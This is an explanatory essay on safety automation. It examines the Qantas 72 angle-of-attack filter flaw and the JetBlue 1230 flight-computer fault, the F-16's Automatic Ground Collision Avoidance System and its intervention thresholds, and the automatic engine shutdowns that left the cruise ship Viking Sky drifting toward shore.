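Three identical air data inertial reference units supply the A330's computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other data. Each unit has its own angle-of-attack vane. At 12:40 local time, unit 1 on the Qantas aircraft began to output brief false values, or spikes, among its correct ones. It was probably labelling the value of one measurement as another. The unit marked most of the false air data as valid.

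The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over manually. Stall and overspeed warnings both sounded, although an aircraft is rarely too slow and too fast at once. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays were fluctuating, so he used the standby instruments and the first officer's display. The first officer was on a rest break, and the captain asked the second officer to call him back. The second officer was still on the interphone when the nose dropped, two minutes and one second after the fault began.

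The flight data recorder, which sampled the angle of attack only once a second, recorded more than 40 spikes before the aircraft landed. Most of them showed 50.6 degrees, when the true angle was about 2 degrees.

### How the filter let a spike through

Systems with three sensors usually take the middle value. If the sensors read 2, 2 and 50 degrees, the middle value is 2 and the wild reading has no effect. Airbus used this method for most of the A330's measurements, but the position of the vanes made it unsuitable for angle of attack. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the middle value wrong even though the left vane is correct.

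The computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept the third for comparison. They checked all three against the middle value 25 times a second. If vane 1 or 2 strayed too far from it, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a vane stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected the air data from its unit for the rest of the flight. A rate limit also kept the value from changing too abruptly in normal use.

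The weak point came at the end of the 1.2 seconds. The computers then took one fresh average of vanes 1 and 2, without comparing it with the third vane and without the rate limit. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulator with this sequence:

| Time after first spike begins | Vane 1 reading | Angle of attack the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | jumps to 50.6° | last good value, 2.3° |
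| before 1 s | returns to normal | still 2.3°, and unit 1 escapes rejection |
| 1.2 s | second spike, 50.6° | average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26° |
| about 1.6 s | returns to normal | falls gradually from 26° |

Both nose-down mechanisms activated at 26 degrees, and their commands of 4 and 6 degrees added up to the 10 degrees of elevator on the flight recorder. The rate limit was working again by then, but it slowed the return to the correct value. As a result, the nose-down command continued for about 1.8 seconds, although the second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the holding period.

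A vane that had failed completely would have done no harm, because the computers would have rejected it after a second. A larger spike, of about 58 degrees, would also have been safer. It would have raised the average above 30 degrees, switching the aircraft to alternate law and removing the stall protection, which would have left a smaller command.

### Why nobody had found the flaw

Airbus originally gave the A330 and its four-engined sister, the A340, the same filtering method as the earlier A320, with no holding period. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 briefly gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct reading from vane 1. Airbus then rewrote the filter to include a holding period. It chose 1.2 seconds because it considered that the longest time an aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old reading. After that the computers needed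 a current value, so Airbus made them take one before they could start another holding period.

Airbus's safety analysis had included this result, which it described as a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and rated hazardous. But the analysis identified only one way it could happen, two units sending wrong angles at the same time, and put the chance of that below one in a billion per flight hour.

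Engineers had looked for failures by working upwards from known equipment faults and downwards from dangerous outcomes. The first method could not reveal this failure, because the manufacturer of the units had never seen or predicted repeated spikes. Airbus knew that vanes produced occasional spikes, but had seen very few per flight. The second method might have revealed the failure if someone had systematically tried every kind of input at the end of the holding period. Nearly 20 years later, the ATSB could not establish how far anyone had done so. Simulators did not help either, because engineers choose which inputs to simulate and nobody had thought of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

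The filter then worked in service for about 16 years. It worked even in September 2006, when the same unit malfunctioned on the same aircraft, which flew for half an hour with false stall warnings but no reported effect on its flight path. During the 2008 flight, the filter blocked almost all the spikes. It failed only when one spike was short enough to escape rejection and another was present at the instant the holding period ended.

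By the end of 2009, the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with this one accident of its kind. The ATSB judged that rate to be within the limit for hazardous failures, which is one per 10 million hours. But a single event is weak evidence of a rate, and the true rate could plausibly be five times higher, which would exceed the limit. Airbus had set itself a much stricter target, one per billion hours.

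### What the captain could do

The elevators moved at about 15 degrees per second, so they needed roughly two-thirds of a second to reach 10 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second, when the elevators were already at or near that position. His pull had no effect until the computers' false angle-of-attack value had fallen far enough. Once the elevators responded, he levelled the aircraft, which had lost 690 feet in 23 seconds, and climbed back to 37,000 feet.

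Near the middle of the aircraft, the recorder measured a vertical acceleration of −0.80 g. Anyone not strapped in therefore accelerated towards the ceiling at 0.8 times the rate of a falling object, covering a metre in about half a second. In the rear cabin, this acceleration was probably above 1.2 g. At least 60 people hit the overhead fittings, and 12 people on board were seriously injured.

A sidestick with full authority might have shortened the dive, but the captain would still have needed time to react, and many people would probably have hit the ceiling anyway. He could also have pulled too hard, which would have thrown people down more violently during the recovery. The ATSB found his response prompt and well judged.

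The crew had a better chance of preventing the dive during the two minutes before it. Switching off the air data part of unit 1 would have removed the false readings, but they had no instruction to do this. The aircraft displayed messages about a fault in the unit's other half, which measures motion and position, but none indicated that the flight controls were at risk. The crew of the 2006 flight had switched off the air data part only after 30 minutes, when they noticed a fault light flickering on the overhead panel.

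The nose dropped again less than three minutes after the first dive, while the Qantas crew were working through the fault messages. This time the aircraft lost 400 feet, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew decided to land at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and asked the airline's engineers for advice on the way. The engineers noticed that the fault messages had unit 1 in common but did not recommend switching it off.

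Eight days after the accident, Airbus sent airlines a procedure for shutting off a unit that behaved like this. On 27 December 2008 another Qantas A330 had the same fault, and its crew switched off the air data in 28 seconds. Earlier crews had the same switch, but this crew knew when to use it. Crews could now use it to prevent a nose-down command, although it still would not have helped once a command was under way.

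### The new filter

Airbus kept the average of vanes 1 and 2 but removed the 1.2-second holding period. The new software adds checks that the three vanes agree and monitors each one for erratic readings. If it detects a problem, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight and suppresses the false stall warnings that would follow. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. Airbus also examined how the computers handled the units' other measurements and changed several of those filters.

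Northrop Grumman, which makes the units, had more trouble fixing its side of the problem. It tried having each unit compare the labels and values it sent with those it should have sent, but this interfered with the unit's fastest tasks. It settled for making an existing self-test more sensitive and having the unit stop transmitting from the failed half if the test detected a serious fault. Nobody established what had triggered the spikes. The ATSB considered software errors, heat, vibration and radio interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

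### JetBlue 1230

Particles of that kind became the main suspected cause of another sudden nose-down movement 17 years later. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air with the autopilot on when its nose dropped for four or five seconds. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the movement, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026 said that 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries.

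JetBlue traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control the surfaces used for pitch and roll. Researchers quoted in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) called the event "uncannily similar" to Qantas 72. The two events felt similar in the cabin, but their faults were probably different. The Qantas computers had followed their instructions correctly using false data from elsewhere, whereas the suspected fault on the JetBlue flight was in the flight control computer itself. The A320 also never had the 1.2-second holding period.

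On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. The problem affected one type of ELAC running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, an elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix.

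The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, except that an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The FAA issued a similar order, which it published in January as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

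For most aircraft, the fix was to reinstall the previous software. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that this took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to *Single Event Upset* by SIDC, Belgium's solar research centre. The repair was quick because Airbus had an older version it still trusted. No such version existed for Qantas 72, and the permanent fix took years.

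### The Sun, a cosmic ray or something else

A high-energy particle can pass through a memory chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. Such particles may come from an eruption on the Sun or, as cosmic rays, from farther away. SIDC considers a cosmic ray more likely than solar radiation because no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October. In August 2026, *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (Thompson, 2026) still linked the computer fault to solar radiation.

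Thompson reports that some researchers want a radiation scale for aviation to help airlines decide when to reroute or ground flights. It could be useful in a solar storm like the one of 11 November 2025, which raised radiation at cruising height to nearly ten times its normal level. But if a stray cosmic ray struck the JetBlue computer on a day without a storm, no forecast would have helped, and the software has to tolerate such strikes at any time.

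The evidence for a particle of either kind is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested a range of possible causes on a simulator containing real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle. That reasoning holds only if the list of causes was complete, and the list Airbus drew up for the A330 in the early 1990s had left out the cause that mattered.

Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers argue that French experts pointed to a switchover between ELACs and did not name solar radiation as a likely cause. The French document, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, mentions a likely switchover, but it is a short notice that relays preliminary information from the American authorities.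 The two explanations may be compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could have made the other take over.

The NTSB does not appear to have published any findings since its preliminary report. EASA's follow-up directive, *AD 2026-0134* (2026), calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

### What redundancy can and cannot do

If people cannot respond within two seconds, the machine has to catch its own errors. Spare sensors and computers can do this well when one fails in a way the others do not, but they help much less when every computer has the same flaw.

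Each A330 flight control computer has two channels that check each other, and Airbus had different teams write their software. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. The channels disagreed during the first Qantas dive only because they sampled the vanes at slightly different moments. This disagreement led the first computer to give up control of the elevators after the command had begun. Another computer with the same filter took over and commanded the second dive. The aircraft dropped into alternate law, which provides less protection, only after that dive, when enough computers had recorded faults.

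Switching between sources or modes creates its own risks. The Qantas filter worked correctly in normal use and while it held an old value, but it could fail as it switched between the two. If the early account of JetBlue 1230 is right, that aircraft also pitched down during a switch from one computer to the other. The ATSB advised designers of critical systems to test how each mode handles different inputs, and to pay particular attention to transitions between modes.

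Limits on the flight computers' authority protected the Qantas aircraft in a way that extra sensors had not. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds, and the filter rejects any vane whose reading is wrong for more than one second. The second mechanism does not work at landing speeds. A pair of spikes therefore could not have caused such a dive just above the runway, where it might have killed everyone on board. A two-second delay at cruising height might have prevented the first dive, though perhaps not the second. It would also have left the aircraft unprotected for two seconds in a real approach to a stall.

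Seat belts were the one protection passengers had that didn't depend on anyone diagnosing the fault. Of the people known to be wearing them on Qantas 72, 7 per cent needed hospital treatment, compared with 32 per cent of those seated without a belt fastened and 52 per cent of those out of their seats. The seat-belt sign was off and the flight had been smooth. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their belts undone, and nine of those who later explained why said they had no particular reason.

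## F-16 ground collision avoidance: acting only when the pilot is out of time

The flight computers on Qantas 72 acted before the captain, who was awake and at the controls, could stop them. By contrast, a fighter pilot who passes out in a hard turn or loses track of which way is up can let an undamaged aircraft fly into the ground. On many US Air Force F-16s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over in the last moments, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it out of the dive.

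Fighter pilots sometimes dive at the ground on purpose, for instance to fire at a target. The system must act early enough to prevent a crash, but acting too early would ruin the attack. The designers therefore made it wait until a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so.

### Why warnings failed

Accident investigators call this kind of crash controlled flight into terrain. US Air Force F-16s had 34 of them between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. (Lockheed Martin makes the F-16 and developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.)

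Engineers tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Conscious pilots often heard warnings while they still had the dive under control, so they learned to ignore the warnings or switched them off.

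Better warnings would not have solved this. A warning has to leave the pilot time to notice it, understand it and pull up, so it must come well before the last safe moment. At that point many pilots on ordinary attack runs are also heading for the ground, and the warning would sound for them too. An automatic system doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it can act later, when far fewer pilots still have the situation under control. Letting the system take the controls therefore made it possible to disturb pilots less.

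Automatic ground collision avoidance took about 30 years to reach squadrons. Engineers had a working system on an experimental F-16 in the 1980s, but operational aircraft could not store enough terrain data, according to *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s because of an analysis of accident data.

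In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that this analysis had counted accidents without the hours flown, so it could not give an accident rate. Once he added the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes also calculated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014.

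### How the system works

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the computer repeats the same steps continuously:

1. It works out the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation.
2. It scans the map ahead and builds a profile of the highest points.
3. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
4. If that path clears the profile, it does nothing.
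5. If the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.
6. It returns control to the pilot.

The third step lets the system wait so long. The computer tests the path of the recovery rather than the path of the dive, so an F-16 can point straight at a mountain without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear it.

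A fixed minimum altitude would be simpler, but it could trigger the recovery too late in a fast, steep dive and would interrupt the pilot needlessly in a shallow one. The F-22 programme still chose a preset altitude when it adopted the recovery manoeuvre without the terrain scanning.

Auto GCAS depends on an accurate terrain map. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) drew on test pilots and engineers who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 versions for their FAA-sponsored study, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*. They report that nearly all the serious faults first discovered in the military systems came from inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data. A mountain that exists only in the database can cause a false activation, much as a faulty vane did on the 737 MAX.

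### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order:

- **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
- **Do not interfere.** Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
- **Prevent collisions.** The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground automatically.

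Ranking collision avoidance last among the system's priorities makes sense because pilots had already switched off earlier systems that annoyed them, and a system can't save anyone while it is off. Fighters routinely dive at the ground and seldom come close to hitting it by accident, so even if only a small proportion of dives triggered the system needlessly, those activations could greatly outnumber the rescues. An unexpected 5 g pull can also be dangerous, especially with another aircraft nearby. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise ranked preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft, and argued that an automatic system could nearly eliminate nuisance activations.

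Under this order of priorities, if engineers cannot find a setting that separates an emergency from an aggressive but intentional manoeuvre, they have to leave the aircraft to the pilot and accept that some pilots will crash. A system that intervened in both cases would probably save fewer people if it led squadrons to turn it off.

The first version of MCAS would have failed the first requirement, because one bad sensor could make it push a safe aircraft towards the ground. A false activation of Auto GCAS sends the aircraft upwards, which is usually safer. But Burns's team found that the pull-up could cause a mid-air collision, and worked on combining Auto GCAS with a second system that avoids other aircraft and can choose among nine manoeuvres.

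### Setting the threshold

Engineers measure how close a dive is to disaster by its available reaction time, which is the time left before a given recovery manoeuvre can no longer clear the ground. Available reaction time is shorter than the time to impact because the aircraft keeps losing height while it pulls out.

Burns's team had test pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles to find out how late they would willingly pull up. The pilots did not want to go below about 1.5 seconds. The team set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. Air Force Magazine describes the pilots' figure as time from impact, but its comparison with the system's threshold makes more sense if both figures are the time left to react.

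The gap between those figures and 1.5 seconds keeps the system from interfering with what the pilot intends to do. A pilot who sees the ground and means to miss it will normally have started pulling up by 1.5 seconds. If nobody has pulled up by 0.8 seconds, the pilot is most likely unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. The computer can't directly measure the pilot's intent, so the designers used the pilot's inaction as evidence of it. By then the pilot would also need more time to intervene than remains, so waiting longer would gain nothing.

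Air Force test teams also plan their own dives by time margin. According to LeClair and colleagues, they treat a margin above 8 seconds as routine, below 4 as medium risk and below 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require an automatic recovery system that is "well tested and trusted." These figures apply to alert crews who expect the dive, and nobody has validated the associated risks statistically.

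Whitcomb and colleagues also used a pilot-activated version of the recovery to develop their nuisance criteria. This presumably helped because the aircraft performs the same manoeuvre every time a pilot dives at the ground and presses a button at the last comfortable moment, so engineers can measure how much time was left.

The main tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, by Shapiro's count. (Fabara gives more than 2,000 recoveries.) These were planned tests, so they are weaker evidence about how the system would handle a corrupted map or an unusual dive that nobody thought to try. Even if they had been a random sample of emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560.

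### What the pilot can still do

Shortly before a recovery, a warning sounds and two sets of chevrons converge on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. A pilot who is able to respond can then fly the recovery by hand.

During an automatic recovery, pulling back on the stick adds to the manoeuvre. In the system's first rescue, in November 2014, the pilot was in a steep strafing attack when Auto GCAS acted. He pulled back too, reached 7 g and recovered at a height of 1,680 feet, although Air Force Magazine gives both this figure and one of just over 500 feet in the same article. Without his help, the aircraft would have come about 1,300 feet closer to the ground. This suits a startled pilot, who will naturally pull back as the ground approaches. Pulling back did not stop MCAS, and on Qantas 72 it had no effect at first.

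The pilot can also end the recovery at any moment or disable the system. Fabara describes the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which pilots can use when they realise they are disoriented and want the autopilot to level the aircraft before Auto GCAS would activate.

An override of this kind protects against false activations, but it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a recovery that is saving their life. LeClair and colleagues recommend that a civil version make it unmistakable that the system is avoiding terrain, partly so that a confused pilot doesn't disconnect it. An unconscious pilot can't cancel the recovery, so the designers had little reason to deny the override to conscious pilots.

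### The rescue of May 2016

In May 2016 a foreign student was practising air combat in an F-16 with the Arizona Air National Guard, while his instructor flew a second F-16. The student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, because forces of that size drain blood from the brain. The aircraft's nose dropped and it accelerated towards the ground in full afterburner, the engine's highest power setting.

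The Air Force later declassified the video from the student's head-up display, which Aviation Week's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* published. A pilots' forum thread, *Auto-GCAS at work*, reproduces the magazine's figures:

| Approximate time | Altitude | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | just over 17,000 ft | not given | student loses consciousness |
| 22 s | 12,320 ft | 587 knots | nose almost 50° down; instructor calls "2 recover!" |
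| 24 s | 10,800 ft | 613 knots | nose 55° down; second call |
| 26 s | 8,760 ft | 652 knots | third call; Auto GCAS begins the recovery |
| just under 30 s | 4,370 ft | not given | lowest point |

Like the six warning systems, the instructor could only warn the pilot. He recognised the problem and called three times in about four seconds, but he had no control over the other aircraft.

At 652 knots in a 55-degree dive, the F-16 was losing about 900 feet every second. A steady 5 g pull from that dive loses roughly 3,800 feet before the aircraft is level, and rolling upright and building up the g take more. The recovery began as high as it did because the last safe moment to start it came several seconds before the aircraft would have hit the ground.

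The student woke during the pull-up and hauled back on the stick, briefly raising the load to 9.1 g. The radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, recorded a minimum of 2,940 feet. That is a wide margin for a system meant to act at the last moment, and the student's own pull explains part of it. Another possible reason is that the computer has to clear the highest points in the area it scans, which may have been well above the ground he crossed.

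The case also exposed a limit of the system. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) notes that Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle. If the pilot is unconscious, the aircraft may keep accelerating, even when a recovery needs less power.

### The record

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave that count at a conference in December 2026, where she also announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In 2012 the U.S. Air Force expected the system to save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of its F-16s, so the count has passed the forecast for people and is close to the forecast for aircraft.

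The number comes from a company that sells the system, but it is more credible because the system acts so late. If it acted five seconds earlier, it would get credit for rescuing many pilots who were about to pull up anyway. In some cases there is hardly any doubt that the system saved the pilot. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness in separate incidents in January and July 2020 and survived because the software took over.

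A count of rescues cannot give a success rate because it omits equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway and activations that pilots did not need. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions, but that figure is not a tally of outcomes in equipped aircraft.

Auto GCAS cannot prevent some crashes. LeClair and colleagues mention a system that an interlock disables while the landing gear is down. This keeps the system from interfering with every landing, but it leaves a pilot who descends too low on approach unprotected. A recovery could also fail if the terrain data omits a hill or the engine is left at the wrong power. Even so, the F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and in September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin adding it to two of its own jets.

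### What is harder in a light aircraft

Private pilots also fly working aircraft into hills. LeClair and colleagues examined how the FAA could approve a version of the system for single-engine propeller aircraft weighing up to 6,000 pounds. Their team fitted NASA's collision avoidance software to a test aircraft with a commercially available autopilot and flew it 53 times, including re-creations of real accidents.

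One difficulty was that civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they have to begin a recovery earlier than an F-16 does. Experience with the military system suggested that an automatic recovery should pull about as hard as a pilot would. If it pulls less hard, it must start while the pilot still has good options, and many activations will be nuisances. In flight tests, however, the software needed less g than the team had expected when it could choose among several escape paths, including turns away from high ground.

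Civil pilots also need more time than test pilots. LeClair and colleagues considered it acceptable for an automatic system to act with 4 to 10 seconds left when an ordinary pilot is unaware and disoriented. Some existing terrain warnings come much earlier. They calculated that, in cruise, the current standard requires a warning about 9 seconds ahead in a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, but 51 seconds ahead at 250 feet per minute. An automatic system that followed those rules would take control from pilots who were in no difficulty.

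In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA's software on a much larger scale for the FAA. It protected the aircraft in 98.5 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated situations. They then ran it on the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. More than 30 per cent of those flights would have had at least one unnecessary activation, mostly near airports, where pilots descend towards the ground to land.

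That comes to almost one affected flight per hour of flying. LeClair and colleagues proposed a goal of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours for cruising over mountains. The two figures cover different conditions, and errors in the recorded altitudes caused some of the activations. Even so, thousands of everyday flights are better evidence than 53 test flights of how often the system would disturb ordinary pilots. The same family of software had caused few nuisances on those test flights. Designers can suppress the system near runways, but this removes some protection close to the ground.

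False activations worry regulators more. In clear daylight, a pilot can see that there is no mountain and disconnect the autopilot, but in cloud they have to check other instruments first, while the aircraft climbs or turns somewhere they did not choose. LeClair and colleagues cited the 737 MAX as proof that regulators must consider the crashes a safety system might cause as well as those it prevents. As part of a wider comparison of collisions prevented and caused, they proposed allowing an equipment fault to create a risk of collision at most once per 100,000 flight hours en route and once per 10,000 near airports.

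Ending the manoeuvre also takes more thought. An F-16 pilot gets control back at once, since a nuisance activation should interrupt the mission as briefly as possible. A private pilot who has just missed a mountain in cloud may not know where it is. LeClair and colleagues therefore preferred that the autopilot keep climbing on the heading at which the danger ended, and advised against levelling off because this could send the aircraft back towards the same slope.

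### Why airliners need an earlier threshold

An aircraft uses 1 g to hold itself up. A 5 g pull therefore leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards, and a 2 g pull leaves about 1 g. From the same shallow dive at the same speed, the weaker pull needs about four times as much height to level out. An airliner that waited as long as an F-16 would often hit the ground during the recovery.

Pulling up harder is a poor option for airliners and heavily loaded aircraft. An F-16 pilot is strapped in and trained for high g, while airline passengers may be standing in the aisle, as many were on Qantas 72. A heavily loaded aircraft may also lack the power to climb over the terrain ahead. For a transport such as the C-130, Burns suggested that turning away might work better than pulling up.

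An automatic system on an airliner can also act sooner, because the crew has no reason to dive toward a hillside and, away from airports, an early activation would rarely interrupt what they meant to do. For similar reasons, an airliner's system for avoiding other aircraft can issue its instructions 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and allow the pilot 5 seconds to respond. This advantage disappears near a runway, because a normal landing and a crash can look much alike until late in the descent.

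Interest in an airliner version grew after an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter crashed in Texas in 2019. FlightGlobal's *Atlas 767 probe sees potential to adapt military terrain-escape system* reports that investigators saw promise in adapting the fighter technology to civil aircraft. The terrain map and path prediction could carry over fairly directly, but the 0.25 to 0.8 second threshold could not, because it depends on a 5 g recovery and on how late fighter test pilots were willing to pull up.

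## Viking Sky: engines that shut themselves down in a storm

Unlike Auto GCAS, which protects a whole aircraft and its pilot, much of the automation in a ship's engine room protects only one machine. On 23 March 2019, the protection systems on the cruise ship Viking Sky stopped its three working engines within a quarter of an hour because their oil pressure was too low. The pressure readings were correct, and the shutdowns probably saved the engines from damage. But they left the ship without propulsion or steering in a storm off the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. The ship drifted to within about its own length of running aground.

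### How the ship made its power

In a diesel-electric ship like Viking Sky, each diesel engine drives a generator. The generators feed switchboards that supply the two electric motors turning the propellers, along with the steering, pumps and lights. The fullest account of the accident, the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), describes four diesel generators. Numbers 1 and 4 could each supply 5,040 kilowatts, and numbers 2 and 3 could each supply 6,720. Each of the two engine rooms held one small and one large generator.

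A film of oil keeps an engine's moving metal parts from rubbing together, overheating and seizing. Each engine on Viking Sky had its own oil tank underneath, called a sump tank. A pump drew oil from the tank through a suction pipe and forced it through the engine, and the oil then drained back into the tank. If the pipe sucked in air, the oil pressure fell.

When oil pressure fell, each engine's control system first sounded an alarm and reduced the engine's load. If the pressure stayed critically low for four seconds, the system stopped the engine. The delay prevented shutdowns during brief dips, which are usually harmless. But MAN, the engine's manufacturer, told investigators that the mouth of the suction pipe must always stay under oil, because even a brief intake of air can keep the pressure down for more than four seconds.

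### Oil in a tilting tank

On the morning of the accident, the crew measured the oil by hand and found 33, 29 and 32 centimetres in the tanks of generators 1, 2 and 4. Generator 3 was out of service. The mouth of each suction pipe was 17.5 centimetres above the bottom of its tank, so the oil covered all three when the ship was level.

But the tanks were more than 8 metres long and the pipes were near one end, where a slight pitch changes the depth considerably. The pipes were also off the centre line, so rolling mattered too. If *a* is the distance along the tank from its middle to the far edge of the pipe's mouth, and *b* is the distance across, the oil there drops by up to

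*a* × tan(pitch) + *b* × tan(roll).

The investigators used this formula to check the tank design. It can also be applied to the ship's motion at the first shutdown, about 1 degree of pitch and 10 degrees of roll:

| Generator | Oil above the pipe's mouth, ship level | Drop at 1° pitch and 10° roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 cm | 14.2 cm |
| 2 | 11.5 cm | 15.2 cm |
| 4 | 14.5 cm | 17.4 cm |

By this estimate, generators 2 and 4 would have sucked in air while generator 1 had about a centimetre to spare. Generators 2 and 4 did stop first, and generator 1 kept running until the ship was rolling to about 14 degrees, which would have lowered its oil by about 17 centimetres at the same pitch.

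The match is partly luck, since the hand measurements could be wrong by a centimetre or more and oil in a moving ship sloshes. SINTEF Ocean, a Norwegian research institute, simulated the sloshing in generator 4's tank and found that the pipe would have been exposed at about the time the engines shut down. If the tank had been filled to the highest level MAN recommended, the same motion would have left the pipe under at least 20 centimetres of oil.

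### From the first shutdown to the blackout

Generator 3 had broken down on 16 March when its turbocharger failed. The ship left Tromsø five days later with strong winds in the forecast. At 12:30 on 23 March it began to cross Hustadvika, a notoriously dangerous stretch of open coast. At 13:17 the crew logged the heavy weather checklist as complete. One item was to optimise the oil levels, but nobody had added any oil since Tromsø.

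At 13:37 the oil pressure in generator 4 fell far enough to set off an alarm and shift some of its load to the other two generators. The pressure recovered within a minute. At 13:45 generator 4 shut down, and generator 2 followed a few seconds later.

With only generator 1 running, the ship slowed below 6 knots. At that speed another automatic system retracted the stabilisers, the underwater fins that reduce rolling. The ship then rolled as far as 12 degrees, which made the remaining engine more likely to suck in air.

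The engineers restarted generator 2 at 13:56 and the crew put the stabilisers back out by hand. Less than three minutes later, generators 1 and 2 shut down and the ship blacked out. An emergency generator started within seconds, but it did not power the propellers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:58 | blackout |
| 14:00 | captain sends a Mayday; the crew then lower both anchors, which do not hold |
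| 14:12 | engineers begin pumping oil into the sump tanks |
| 14:22 | generator 2 is running and connected |
| 14:27 | ship drifts over a rock charted at a depth of 10 metres |
| 14:31 | port propulsion motor has power |
| 14:37 | both motors are working, giving 1 to 5 knots |

Restoring useful propulsion had taken 39 minutes. The ship had been drifting at about 4 knots, covering its own length of 228 metres in just under two minutes. The first rescue helicopter arrived at 15:03 and the first tug about two hours later, so neither would have come in time to prevent a grounding.

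Helicopters evacuated 460 passengers over the next 18 hours. Nineteen passengers were injured, one of them seriously. The ship reached Molde the following afternoon under its own power, with tugs attached.

### Right for each engine, wrong for the ship

Each engine's control system worked independently, which is normally an advantage because a fault in one cannot stop the others. But each system acted on the condition of its own engine, regardless of how many other engines were still running or how close the ship was to the shore, which is the same kind of failure as in Wiener's bottle factory.

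The captain would presumably have risked an engine to save the ship. An engineer designing protection for a single engine has good reason to stop it when the oil pressure fails, especially on a ship with three others. That reasoning no longer holds when the same cause affects every engine. Viking Sky's sump tanks all had similar shallow designs, the same crew had let the oil run low in every tank in use, and the same waves tilted them. The ship's extra engines therefore gave it little protection against this failure, much as the A330's extra flight computers gave it little protection against a flawed filter they all shared.

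Moving load away from generator 4 put more load on two engines that were also short of oil. It would have been sensible if generator 4 had been the only engine in trouble.

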